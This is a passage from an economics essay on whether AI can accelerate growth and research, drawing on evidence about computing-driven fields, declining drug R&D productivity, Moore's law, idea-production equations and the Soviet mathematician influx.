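The usual objection is that automation comes too slowly in both scenarios. The blogger Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. Jones and Tonetti extrapolate from a period when firms automated about 2 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, using data that end between 2017 and 2023. They give rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class as examples of tasks that people will probably still do for several decades. Bayesian Investor thinks AI will outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth depends on, because a system that can learn generally doesn't require somebody to invent a separate machine for each task. On this view, the value of σ between human and automated tasks soon stops mattering, and energy or some other physical input becomes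 the weak link.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, also objects to the model's structure. In the model, an idea improves machines at every task, whereas real inventors concentrate on whatever is holding production back, as loom makers did once yarn was cheap. The model also has no digital workers, which firms could add as fast as they could buy hardware. Finally, it doesn't separate ideas about AI from other ideas, so AI cannot specifically speed up its own development.

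Coey's first point also applies to ordinary computers. Firms had strong incentives to automate the tasks that computers left undone, but after fifty years of trying, growth was still near 2 percent. Faster growth therefore depends on AI being able to do the bottleneck work itself, which is what Bayesian Investor claims. Earlier computers mostly could not do that work. Jones and Tonetti's own equations give explosive growth if AI can do all of it. They disagree with their critics largely about timing, and we cannot determine from records of past automation when robots will be able to do jobs such as wiring a house.

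### Where computing is most of the work

In some fields, most of the work is calculation, so fewer weak links should limit the gains from computing. Thompson and colleagues measured how results improved with computing power in five such fields. The last column gives the share of the variation in results that is associated with variation in computing power.

| Field | Yearly growth in computing power | Gain from ten times the computing power | Variation explained |
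|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 38% | 242 rating points | 88% |
| Go | 95% | 246 rating points | 49% |
| Weather (temperature three days ahead) | 51% | error smaller by 0.33°F | 94% |
| Protein folding | 145% | 6.7 points on a 100-point accuracy scale | 87% |
| Oil exploration (BP, offshore) | 70% | success rate higher by 43 percentage points | 85% |

The evidence is much better for some rows than for others. The protein figures come from only five systems, because hardly anyone in the field reported how much computing they had used. Thompson and colleagues meant to study four oil companies but had usable data for only one. The BP figure also leaves out a decline in the success rate, which fell by 14 points a year at constant computing power as the company used up the easier sites. Computing power growing at 70 percent a year would have offset only about 10 of those points.

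The last column probably overstates computing's contribution. Computing power and programming methods improved together over the years, so a simple comparison attributes much of the benefit of better methods to the hardware. In chess, this error could be large. Thompson and colleagues cite a test in which a modern chess program, limited to the speed of an ordinary 1994 personal computer, would have played at the level of the world champion Garry Kasparov. IBM needed a supercomputer to reach that level a few years later. This is hard to reconcile with the estimate that everything except computing power accounts for only 12 percent of the progress. Thompson and colleagues reply that engineers in these fields test directly whether more computing gives better results, and that the owners would not otherwise have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it. This is convincing evidence that computing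 helped, but it does not establish the percentages.

The main finding of "The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power" is that computing power had to grow exponentially for results to improve by a steady amount each year. A chess program looks ahead through the possible moves. If each player has ten options at every turn, looking four moves ahead means checking 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means checking a million. Each additional move takes ten times as much computation as the last and makes the program stronger by roughly the same amount. Weather models divide the atmosphere into blocks, and halving the blocks' length, width and height takes eight times the computation. Forecasters also run the same model 50 or 100 times from slightly different starting conditions, because small measurement errors can grow into large forecast errors.

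How small this return looks depends partly on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, and the 242 rating points gained from ten times the computing power mean that a program can expect to score about 80 percent in a match against the same program running on the original computing power. Few people would call that a small gain. Temperature errors are in ordinary degrees, so the weather figures are easier to interpret.

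Weather forecasting also comes closest of the five to a case where only one input soared. Computing power at the American weather agency, NOAA, grew nearly a trillionfold between 1956 and 2017. The agency's staff shrank from almost 13,000 in 1997 to 11,000 in 2015, although satellites and other instruments supplied more and better measurements. The average error in the three-day temperature forecast fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017. At 0.33 degrees for each tenfold increase in computing power, growth of 51 percent a year reduces the error by 0.06 degrees a year, or 2.7 degrees over the 45 years, close to the actual 2.8.

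Progress was steady for half a century, but it never accelerated. By the same arithmetic, computing power would have to grow about eightfold every year for forecasts to improve five times faster. A sudden hundredfold increase would bring eleven years of improvement at once, after which forecasts would improve no faster than before.

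## Faster laboratory tools and fewer new drugs per dollar

Weather forecasts kept improving as computing power grew, but the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, even though several laboratory tools improved by factors of hundreds or more. The tools helped mainly with the early stages of drug development. The later stages consist of giving a drug to patients and waiting to see its effects.

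### From a target to an approved drug

Researchers usually start with a target, most often a protein that contributes to a disease. They screen a library of chemical compounds by testing each one for an effect on the target, and chemists then make variants of the most promising ones. Researchers test the best candidates in animals to check for toxicity and find a dose. If the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows it, trials in people follow. Phase 1 mainly tests safety, Phase 2 tests for the first signs that the drug works in patients, and Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a much larger group.

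Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024), in *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, estimated what each stage involved between 2000 and 2018. These are their averages:

| Stage | Months | Patients per trial | Cost per candidate ($ million) | Candidates that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal work | 31 | – | 11.8 | 68.0% |
| Phase 1 | 28 | 51 | 7.1 | 60.2% |
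| Phase 2 | 34 | 235 | 21.0 | 35.9% |
| Phase 3 | 38 | 630 | 89.3 | 65.5% |
| FDA review | 16 | – | 2.6 | 88.3% |

Multiplying the figures in the last column gives an overall success rate of 8.5 percent. Successive phases overlap a little, so the whole process takes just under ten years, about seven of them after the first human dose. Developing a successful drug costs $173 million, including studies after approval. Adding the money spent on failed candidates raises this to $516 million, and adding the return that investors could have earned elsewhere in the meantime raises it to $879 million.

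Other estimates range from $314 million to almost $4.5 billion. The laboratory figure is the least certain, because companies do not publish laboratory costs for each candidate. In *Drug Development*, Sertkaya and Berger (2024) took the ratio of laboratory to trial costs from an earlier study, which relied partly on data from anonymous companies.

With twelve candidates for every approval, laboratory work costs about $139 million per approved drug. Companies would save all of that if the work became free. They would save slightly more, about $148 million, if the share of candidates passing Phase 2 doubled, because they would need only half as many candidates in the laboratory and the first two phases.

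### Eroom's law

*Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012), by Jack Scannell, then a drug industry analyst, and three colleagues, drew attention to the decline. Combinatorial chemistry, which joins chemical building blocks in many combinations at once, let a chemist make perhaps 800 times as many compounds per year over the 1980s and 1990s. By 2012, DNA sequencing had become over a billion times faster since the 1970s. Working out a protein's shape with X-rays took at most a thousandth as many hours as it had 50 years earlier, and robots had cut the cost of screening a library of compounds tenfold since the mid-1990s.

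From 1950 to 2010, however, the number of new drugs the FDA approved per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years. Scannell and his colleagues called this Eroom's law, "Moore" spelled backwards, after Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a computer chip.

The FDA kept approving 20 to 30 new drugs a year until around 2010 while spending rose sharply, according to Scannell's *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*. The US Congressional Budget Office's *Research and Development in the Pharmaceutical Industry* reports that the industry spent $83 billion on research in 2019, about ten times its yearly spending in the 1980s.

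The 2012 paper proposed four causes. The first is the "better than the Beatles" problem. Songwriters would struggle if every new song had to beat the Beatles and everyone could hear the Beatles' records for free. Drug companies face a similar problem once patents expire. Cheap generic copies rose from about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 to over 90 percent. A good, cheap blood pressure pill makes the next one hardly worth selling, even though it doesn't make the next one harder to discover. Companies therefore move to diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, where research has mostly failed.

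Regulators also became more cautious. After the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects, the US Congress in 1962 required companies to prove that new drugs worked, and the requirements have grown since. Stricter regulation cannot explain falling research productivity in general, because productivity has also fallen in computer chips, which no agency has to approve.

The third cause is a tendency to throw money at research, because being first to market used to pay so well. Some of the measured decline may therefore reflect wasteful spending rather than harder science. The last cause is a bias toward basic research and brute force. Managers overestimated how much understanding molecules better and testing more of them would improve the odds that a drug works in patients.

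A bottleneck in clinical trials could explain why better laboratory tools brought little benefit, but not why the number of new drugs per dollar fell a hundredfold. Something must also have made each new drug more expensive, and all four proposed causes could have done so. The measure is crude, because a vaccine that saves millions of lives and a drug that adds little to existing ones each count as one approval.

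### How well a laboratory test predicts effects in patients

Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, built a model to explain why testing more compounds had helped so little. In the model, each compound has one score for its result in a laboratory test and another for how well it would work in patients. Both scores follow a bell curve. The correlation between them, which Scannell and Bosley call the test's predictive validity, is 0 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one.

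Suppose one compound in 100 would work in patients, and researchers accept only those with the highest test scores. The table shows the share of accepted compounds that would work, calculated from the model.

| Compounds tested for each one accepted | Correlation of 0.4 | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 21% | 34% |
| 100,000 | 28% | 46% |
| 1,000,000 | 35% | 57% |

Raising the correlation from 0.4 to 0.5 helps about as much as testing a hundred times as many compounds. Scannell and Bosley think many drug researchers would consider a difference of 0.1 small or undetectable, whereas anyone would notice a hundredfold increase in testing. The comparison depends on how rare good compounds are. If only one in 100,000 would work, the same gain in correlation helps more than a tenfold increase in testing but less than a hundredfold one.

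Several weaker tests are a poor substitute for one accurate test. In one example, a tenth of the compounds would work, and each test passes the top tenth. A single test whose scores have a correlation of 0.9 with how well the compounds work requires screening 14 compounds for each good one found. Two tests in a row at 0.7 require 33, and three at 0.6 require 70, because the weaker tests wrongly reject most of the good compounds. The single test finds about 70 percent of the good compounds, while the three tests together find only about 14 percent.

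Scannell and Bosley suggest that good tests fall out of use because they succeed. Tests on infected animals predicted well which antibiotics would cure people, so researchers found the antibiotics, the patents expired, and companies lost interest in the field. The diseases that remain are those with poor tests. A slow decline in the average quality of tests could then cancel enormous gains in speed. This would also explain why the 1950s and 1960s were so productive. Doctors could test very few compounds, but they tried them on patients, with few of today's safeguards, and so observed the effect they cared about.

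The model shows only that this could have happened. Nobody has measured the average correlation over time, because that would require giving large numbers of unpromising compounds to people. There is indirect evidence that laboratory findings are often unreliable. *Managing risks in drug discovery* describes an attempt to repeat 53 landmark cancer studies, in which the main findings held up in only six. But this measures a different weakness, since a result can be repeatable in mice and still not hold in people.

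AI researchers have a version of the same problem, because they test ideas in small experiments and hope the results will hold in the largest models.

### The limit on gains from faster steps

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, offers a more general way to calculate what faster tools are worth. (He is a different economist from Chad Jones, who studied weak links in the wider economy.) In his framework, research consists of many tasks, some done by people and some by machines, which include microscopes as well as AI. A laboratory has a fixed budget and divides it among the tasks as well as it can. If machines become infinitely good at tasks that take up a share s of the budget, and σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below 1, the rate of progress is multiplied by

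(1/(1 − s))^(1/(1 − σ)).

This is larger than the gain from infinite software in Jones and Tonetti's calculation, because the laboratory can spend the money it saves on the remaining tasks. Machines and other non-labor inputs account for about a third of American research spending. At a σ of 0.5, making all of these inputs infinitely good would raise the rate of progress by a factor of 1.5², or 2.25. If AI performs only half of the machine tasks, the factor is 1.44.

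The same formula gives a rough limit for drugs. According to Sertkaya and colleagues, laboratory and animal work accounts for 27 percent of the cost of an approved drug including failures, or 40 percent with the cost of capital added. Making that work free would multiply the number of drugs per dollar by 1.9 or 2.8 at a σ of 0.5, but only by 1.4 or 1.7 at a σ of zero.

The difference between the two values of σ corresponds to Scannell and Bosley's argument. If laboratory work were free, companies would do far more of it, hoping to send better candidates into trials. This would work only if the laboratory tests predict how drugs perform in patients. If they do not, extra testing cannot substitute for trials, and σ is close to zero.

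Jones bases the value of 0.5 mainly on a 2019 study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields. That study examined how a team's results depended on its different members, so it is weak evidence about how results depend on people and machines. His framework also accounts for money but not time. A company can pay to run more trials at once, but spending more does not shorten a trial that has to run for five years.

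Larger gains are possible if AI also takes over work that people now do. With infinitely good machines and a σ of 0.5, progress would be 4 times faster if AI took over a quarter of the human tasks and 225 times faster if it took over 90 percent. Jones expects drug development to speed up only modestly, because so much of it is experimentation. He points to AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes, as an enormous improvement in one task that did little by itself to speed up drug design.

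### The recovery since 2010

The number of new drugs per dollar stopped falling around 2010, as Ringel, Scannell and two colleagues reported in *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020). Scannell describes the improvement as modest compared with the earlier fall. The FDA approved 60 percent more new drugs in the 2010s than in the decade before, and CBO (2025) expects about 44 approvals a year from now on.

Better genetic methods probably explain some of the improvement. For a rare disease caused by a single faulty gene, researchers can identify the right patients and build a laboratory model with the same fault. This fits Scannell and Bosley's theory well, because productivity improved where the tests improved. But trials for rare diseases are often small, and the drugs can sell for very high prices, so companies had other reasons to develop them. The new drugs also have fewer eligible patients on average,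 so the count of approvals overstates the improvement in health.

Deloitte's *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move* estimates that large companies spent an average of $1.19 billion to bring a drug to market in 2010 and $2.67 billion in 2025. Their expected return on research fell from 10.1 percent to 1.2 percent in 2022, then recovered to 7.0 percent in 2025. Without the new obesity and diabetes drugs, the 2025 figure would be 2.9 percent. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024), which analyzed more than 80,000 trials from 2012 to 2023, also found no lasting turnaround and attributed this to failures late in testing.

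Companies have not run short of drug candidates. Fierce Biotech's *Biopharma R&D pipeline shrinks for 1st time in 30 years* reports that the number of drugs in development rose from 5,995 in 2001 to 23,875 in 2025, before dipping slightly. The number in development grew about fourfold while yearly approvals roughly doubled.

### COVID-19 vaccines

In 2020, governments and companies tried to speed up every step of vaccine development at once. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on January 11. The American company Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine two days later. It gave the first volunteer a dose on March 16, began Phase 3 on July 27, and received emergency authorization from the FDA on December 18, eleven months after settling on the design.

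Eleven months was still much faster than the previous record, about four years for the mumps vaccine in the 1960s. Companies planned each trial phase before the last had finished, and regulators examined results as they came in. The US government paid for factories to produce doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, a risk that few companies would take with their own money. Moderna enrolled about 30,000 volunteers, and the virus was spreading so widely that 196 of them caught COVID-19 within four months, 185 of them in the placebo group. For a rarer disease, the same trial would have taken years or needed many more volunteers.

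The Covid-19 vaccines are the best evidence in this field that people can relieve a bottleneck in testing if they want to badly enough. But their short development time leaves out the years researchers had already spent on related coronaviruses and on messenger RNA, the molecule that carries the vaccine's instructions into cells. The virus also turned out to be an easy target for a vaccine, unlike HIV, which still has no vaccine after decades of well-funded research.

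Development of ordinary drugs did not speed up in the same way. Deloitte attributes the faster development during the emergency to flexible regulation, trial plans agreed in advance and unusually coordinated investment, all of which faded as the emergency passed. Average Phase 3 times rose another 12 percent in 2024.

### Drugs found with AI

AI has so far helped most with the chemistry. In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), Jayatunga and colleagues found that 80 to 90 percent of AI-discovered drugs had passed Phase 1, well above the usual rate, but only about 40 percent had passed Phase 2, close to the usual rate. The Phase 2 figure is based on about ten drugs. The pattern is plausible, since AI can design a safe, well-absorbed molecule even if its target turns out not to matter in the disease. On Sertkaya and colleagues' figures, raising the Phase 1 pass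 rate from 60 to 85 percent would cut the cost per approved drug by about an eighth.

Scannell expected AI's overall effect to be modest in the near term for a related reason. AI systems that learn from biological data need data that resemble the real problem, but for poorly treated diseases the data come largely from the laboratory models that have failed to identify good drugs. He was writing mainly about systems that recognize patterns in existing data. A system that could invent better laboratory models or design better trials would address the bottleneck directly. In Century of Bio's *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, a biotech investor accepts that rising trial costs are the main cause of the decline, but still expects AI to produce better medicines.

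The most advanced test is rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. The company says it had a candidate about 18 months after starting work on the target and began human trials about a year later. Industry estimates for the same steps are often five years or more. In a Phase 2 trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose could breathe out 98 milliliters more air after 12 weeks, while those on placebo could breathe out 20 milliliters less. The result is encouraging, but the high-dose group had only 18 patients.

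Insilico gave the drug to the first Phase 3 patient in September 2026. In its announcement, *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3*, the company describes the trial as the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well. Phase 1 began in early 2022, so testing in people would take about eight years, slightly longer than the average for drugs found without AI.

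## More researchers to keep computer chips improving

Chip makers, like drug companies, have to spend increasing amounts on research for the same result, but they have raised their spending fast enough to keep progress steady. From 1971 to 2014 the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, as Moore's law predicts, rising roughly three million-fold. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They treat the pace of doubling as constant, so by their measure research productivity fell by the same factor, or about 6.8 percent a year.

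### What counts as a researcher

The 18 is based on research spending, not a head count. Bloom and his co-authors added up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 companies that make chip-making equipment, then divided it by the average income of American men with a college degree. They call the result the effective number of researchers. Clancy's review for the OECD, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, gives the example of an industry that spends $20 million on research when a scientist earns $20,000. It has 1,000 effective researchers, even if half the money goes on equipment and it employs only 500. If spending and salaries both quadruple, the effective number is still 1,000.

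The measure covers all research effort, including machines and materials, so it does not show how much of the 18-fold rise came from adding people.

It is also hard to tell which spending served Moore's law. In 1970, 75 percent of Intel's patents were for semiconductors, but by 2010 only 8 percent were. In the working paper of the same title, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) used patents to estimate how much of each company's research to include. Their estimates of the rise in research effort ranged from 8-fold to 26-fold, depending on the method. Intel's own effort rose 347-fold, but Intel was a newcomer in 1971, with 0.4 percent of the industry's research.

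### Crops, medicine and the whole economy

Bloom and colleagues repeated the exercise for several other fields. The ranges for crops depend on which kinds of research they included. They measured progress against diseases in years of life saved, and those ranges depend on whether they counted scientific articles or clinical trials as research effort.

| Field | Period | Yearly change in research productivity |
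|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | −6.8% |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −6.2% to −9.9% |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | −4.4% to −7.3% |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | −3.3% to −6.1% |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | +1.3% to −3.4% |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | −3.5% |
| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | −3.7% to −7.2% |
| Cancer | 1975–2006 | −0.6% to −5.7% |
| US economy (TFP) | 1930–2015 | −5.3% |

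The decline was not always steady. For two groups of cancers, research productivity rose substantially between 1975 and the mid-1980s before it fell.

Some critics object to studying single technologies because progress consists mainly of inventing new ones, as when cars replaced horses. Data for the whole US economy partly address this objection, since total factor productivity (TFP) should reflect new technologies as well as improvements to old ones. American research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while TFP growth has fallen by somewhat less than half, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. But TFP is a poor measure of invention. Clancy cites work that attributes part of the slowdown in TFP growth since 2000 to changes such as consumers spending more on services and workers moving less often.

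Another objection is that steady percentage growth is a strange thing to expect. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* points out that 25 doublings make a chip about 32 million times as dense, so the latest doubling added vastly more transistors than the first. It puts the rise in the number of researchers at 25-fold and considers that unsurprising. Corn is a milder example. With roughly constant research, American yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year between 1980 and 2008, so the growth rate fell from 1.5 to 1 percent a year.

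Both ways of measuring are valid, but the AI forecasts define a speed-up relative to an existing exponential trend, so the percentage is the relevant measure for them.

### Why the pace stayed the same

The number of chip researchers grew along with equipment, funding and customers, so this was not a case of one input growing while the others stayed fixed. A new chip factory cost on the order of ten million dollars around 1970 and several billion by 2014. Computers, and later phones, created a huge market for better chips, and Bloom and his co-authors think this demand is why companies kept paying for research even as it got much harder.

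Chip companies also treated Moore's law as a target. They planned products around the next doubling and hired as many researchers as they needed to reach it. If effort rises because the work gets harder, a steady pace is weak evidence about what more effort would have achieved. The industry might have gone faster with 50 times as many researchers, but companies had little reason to pay for them.

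### The growth equation

Economists describe the relationship between effort and progress with an equation, given here in the form used in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of estimation methods by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

A is the level of the technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip, I is research effort, and θ is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as the technology improves. The exponent λ measures how much progress immediately speeds up when effort rises. Doubling effort doubles the pace if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41 percent if λ is 0.5, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work.

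For A to grow at a steady rate, I^λ has to grow as fast as A^β. The growth rate of the technology is then λ/β times the growth rate of effort. This ratio, r, is the returns to research, the number of times the technology doubles for each doubling of effort. (A value above 1 is also, roughly, what AI research would need in order to keep accelerating on fixed hardware.)

Transistor counts grew by about 35 percent a year, compounded continuously, and effort by about 7 percent, so r was about 5. With λ at 1, as Bloom and colleagues assume, β is 0.2, and each doubling of transistor counts takes about 15 percent more research than the one before. For the US economy, β is above 3 and r is only about 0.3. Relative to the progress made, ideas about chips therefore became harder to find much more slowly than ideas in general. Research productivity in chips fell so fast because transistor counts were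 growing rapidly.

The equation also gives an estimate of what the additional researchers achieved. If research effort had stayed at its 1971 level, the number of transistors per chip would have risen about a thousandfold by 2014 instead of three millionfold, and by then each doubling would have taken eight years.

### A tenfold rise in effort

Suppose chip makers had suddenly increased their research effort tenfold. The initial pace of improvement depends on λ. If λ is 1, the pace also rises tenfold, and transistor counts double about every ten weeks. The pace then falls as ideas get harder to find. The table gives the pace as a multiple of the old one. The first column assumes that effort stays constant after the jump, and the other two assume that it resumes growing by 7 percent a year.

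| Time after the jump | λ = 1, constant effort | λ = 1, growing effort | λ = 0.5, growing effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 10 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 1 year | 5.9 | 6.2 | 2.9 |
| 5 years | 2.2 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| 10 years | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 20 years | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

If effort stays constant after the sudden increase, the pace returns to normal in about 13 years, by which time chips have 100,000 times as many transistors as at the start. If effort keeps growing at 7 percent a year, the pace gradually slows toward its old rate, and chips end up about 33 years ahead of where they would have been. Effort growing at 7 percent a year also takes about 33 years to rise tenfold, so in the long run the sudden increase brings forward progress that would have come anyway.

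Progress would still be very fast for a while. In the first five years, chips would advance as far as they normally do in more than 23 years if λ is 1, or in more than 13 if it is 0.5. Under this equation, a large and sudden increase in researchers speeds up progress for several years. The chip industry, which people often cite as evidence that adding researchers does not speed things up, never tried such an increase. Its research effort took over three decades to rise tenfold, and ideas got harder to find at the same rate.

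The calculation's ten-week doubling time is optimistic. Making a batch of advanced chips takes about three months, and engineers need to see how one design performs before they finalize the next.

### How uncertain the returns are

The chip record cannot distinguish between the last two columns of the table. Effort and transistor counts both grew steadily, which fits λ = 1 with β = 0.2 as well as it fits λ = 0.5 with β = 0.1, because only the ratio affects steady growth. Separating them requires a case in which effort changed abruptly. Bloom and colleagues note that economists have no consensus on λ. They also expect it to be lower for a sudden expansion than for a gradual one, because doubling research within a year would cause more duplication and use up the best candidates. Their own value of 1 is therefore a doubtful guide to the sudden increase that AI forecasters expect.

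The ratio is somewhat better known. If research effort rose 8-fold, r is about 7, and if it rose 26-fold, r is about 4.6. Intel's own research gives 2.6. But r also depends on how progress is measured. If engineers halve the width of a transistor, four times as many fit in the same area, which counts as one doubling of the technology by width but two by density. An r of 5 for density is therefore an r of 2.5 for width. For the same reason, an r for chips can't be compared directly with an r for corn.

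The speeds in the table do not have this weakness, because they depend only on λ and on how fast effort had to grow to keep the old pace. In the US economy as a whole, research productivity fell by about 5 percent a year, not much slower than in chips, so the boost from a tenfold rise in effort would fade over a similar number of years. The extra effort would eventually roughly double TFP. That is much smaller than a 100,000-fold increase in transistors, but it equals more than 40 years of ordinary TFP growth.

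### Whether researchers got worse

Part of the apparent decline in research productivity may come from a decline in the average researcher's ability. The share of Americans who work in research has tripled since the 1960s. Ekerdt and Wu (2024) estimate in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* that researchers' average ability fell by about 49 percent between 1960 and 2017, mainly because many more people went to college.

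They infer this from earnings. Researchers who left for other work had earned less than those who stayed, which suggests that people who were close to choosing other work were weaker researchers than average. Earnings among researchers also became more unequal as the profession grew, as one would expect if it was admitting a wider range of people.

Ekerdt and Wu (2026) add more direct evidence in an appendix. Scientists and engineers in a survey that began in 1997 had lower and more varied aptitude scores than those in one that began in 1979, while other workers showed no such change. Inventors who first patented in the 2010s received about 43 percent fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjustment for the year of the patent. Ekerdt and Wu caution that the later inventors may have been less experienced rather than less able, or may have needed longer to learn what others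 had already discovered.

Dividing research spending by wages should correct for this, because weaker researchers earn less. But the wage used is the average college graduate's income, so the correction works only if the average graduate's ability stays the same. If the average ability of chip researchers fell as much as Ekerdt and Wu estimate for the whole country, the 18-fold rise in effort was about ninefold. That is still a large increase, and chip improvement did not accelerate.

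The distinction matters more for forecasts. Average researcher ability stops falling once the research share of the workforce stops rising, and Ekerdt and Wu's prediction of long-run economic growth is 1.85 times higher when they separate this effect from ideas getting harder to find. The effect would also not apply to AI researchers, since the millionth copy of a system is as able as the first.

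### Whether ideas or growth got harder to find

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, used 45 years of data on American firms' patents to study two steps separately, from research to ideas and from ideas to growth. They found no decline in the first step, as patents per unit of research input have increased. In the second step, firms whose patents grew faster also became more productive faster, and this link has stayed fairly steady. But the growth that firms achieved apart from any change in their patents fell.

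Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas have become harder to sell. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* argues that if lower gains per researcher are the main constraint, a large number of AI researchers is exactly what the economy needs. If Fort and her co-authors are right, AI researchers would still help, because patents are still associated with growth, but they would not remove the other causes of the slowdown.

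Patents are a doubtful count of ideas, because a company can split one invention into several patents and many companies file them to protect themselves in court. The argument is also weak for chips, because transistor counts do not depend on sales. Chip makers needed more research for each doubling of the transistor count, whatever happened to growth elsewhere.

### People and equipment

The chip figures combine researchers with their equipment, which is their most important limitation for drawing lessons about AI. Studies of American research as a whole have separated the two. *The Role of R&D Factors in Economic Growth* reports that equipment and other non-labor inputs grew much faster than the research workforce and accounted for at least 77 percent of the growth in ideas since the early 1960s. If the same was true of chips, much of the 18-fold rise in "researchers" was an increase in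 equipment.

Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, estimated the elasticity of substitution (σ) between research labor and research capital at 0.7 to 0.8, using patent applications from 1968 to 2019 as the measure of output. They conclude that the capital needed to find ideas has become scarce. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with equipment growing much faster than staff, unless researchers' need for equipment grew faster still. The other study's results also suggest that labor and capital are complements, but according to that study, people were the input that fell behind.

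Their σ is close to the manufacturing estimate of 0.7, but it comes from research itself. With equal weights, it implies that ten times as many researchers with the same equipment would produce ideas about 2.5 times as fast. It would also limit the speedup from adding researchers alone to between 5 and 16 times.

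## Sudden changes in the supply of scientists and research money

Chip makers raised their research effort gradually, so their record cannot show how much a field speeds up when its effort suddenly jumps. Political events have occasionally caused sudden gains or losses of research effort for reasons unrelated to the state of the science. When the Soviet Union collapsed, about a thousand of its mathematicians moved abroad. The Nazi government dismissed about a sixth of the chemists at German and Austrian universities, and some of them restarted their careers in America. Between 1998 and 2003, the US Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research.

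### Soviet mathematicians in the United States

Mathematics needs little equipment, so one would expect additional mathematicians to increase its output. Soviet mathematicians had worked in near isolation for decades. The authorities opened their letters and required them to get special permission to publish abroad. As a result, Soviet and American mathematicians specialized in different fields. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers for every American paper in integral equations, but only 0.06 in statistics.

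Borjas and Doran, in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), used this difference to study what happened when 336 Soviet mathematicians moved to the United States. For about 29,000 Americans who had published before 1990, they measured how closely each person's mix of fields matched the Soviet mix. One measure was a correlation, which is 1 if the two mixes match perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. They then compared how each person's output changed after 1992. Americans in fields the Soviets had neglected were the comparison group, since few émigrés worked in those fields and only 5 percent of the references in the most American fields were to articles in Soviet-dominated ones. Hardly anyone had expected the Soviet Union to fall, so mathematicians had not chosen their fields with an influx in mind.

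The émigrés were few but exceptionally productive, publishing an average of 27 papers each between 1992 and 2008, compared with 7 for the Americans. In the ten most Soviet fields, their share of the papers by established mathematicians in the United States rose from almost nothing to about 12 percent. They also brought results that Americans did not know. Persi Diaconis of Harvard had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might be able to help. He then asked a Soviet visitor, Nicolai Reshetikhin, whose colleagues at home had worked a lot on such problems.

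Most Americans in the same fields nevertheless did worse. A mathematician with a correlation of 1 published 0.13 fewer papers a year than one with a correlation of 0, or 2.2 fewer over 17 years, which is about a third of the average of 6.8 papers. But almost nobody overlapped so completely. The ten most prolific Americans had correlations between about 0 and 0.63, and the average among Americans who supervised doctoral students was 0.09, which implies a loss of only about 3 percent.

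The most exposed quarter of mathematicians also wrote about a fifth fewer papers in the most-cited tenth. Those who coauthored with an émigré avoided this decline but did not gain, and they may have been stronger to begin with.

Complete overlap made a mathematician about 50 percent more likely to stop publishing in any given year and 17 percentage points more likely to change institutions. Young mathematicians suffered most. Those who left a university that hired an émigré typically went to a much less productive one.

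The main reason was a shortage of jobs. American doctorate-granting departments employed 6,008 full-time mathematicians with doctorates in 1990–91 and 6,147 four years later, and the number in the best departments fell. Harvard's president and Arthur Jaffe, who chaired its mathematics department, asked 54 foundations for money to help Soviet mathematicians settle in America, but all of them refused.

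To find out whether total output rose, Borjas and Doran predicted what the established Americans would have published without the influx. For the 1990s they extrapolated from each person's earlier career. For the longer period they used their estimates of the influx's effect and removed it. These are the results in papers per year:

| Period | Predicted without the influx | Americans' actual papers | Émigrés' papers | Actual total |
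|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992–1999 | 9,482 | 8,875 | 371 | 9,246 |
| 1992–2008 | 7,548 | 7,399 | 432 | 7,831 |

Chance could explain the difference between each total and its prediction. The émigrés roughly made up for the papers that Americans no longer wrote.

The number of people paid to do mathematics hardly changed, because universities mostly replaced some mathematicians with others. This is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that adding researchers does not add research. AI systems that do mathematics need no university posts, so the number of posts would not limit them.

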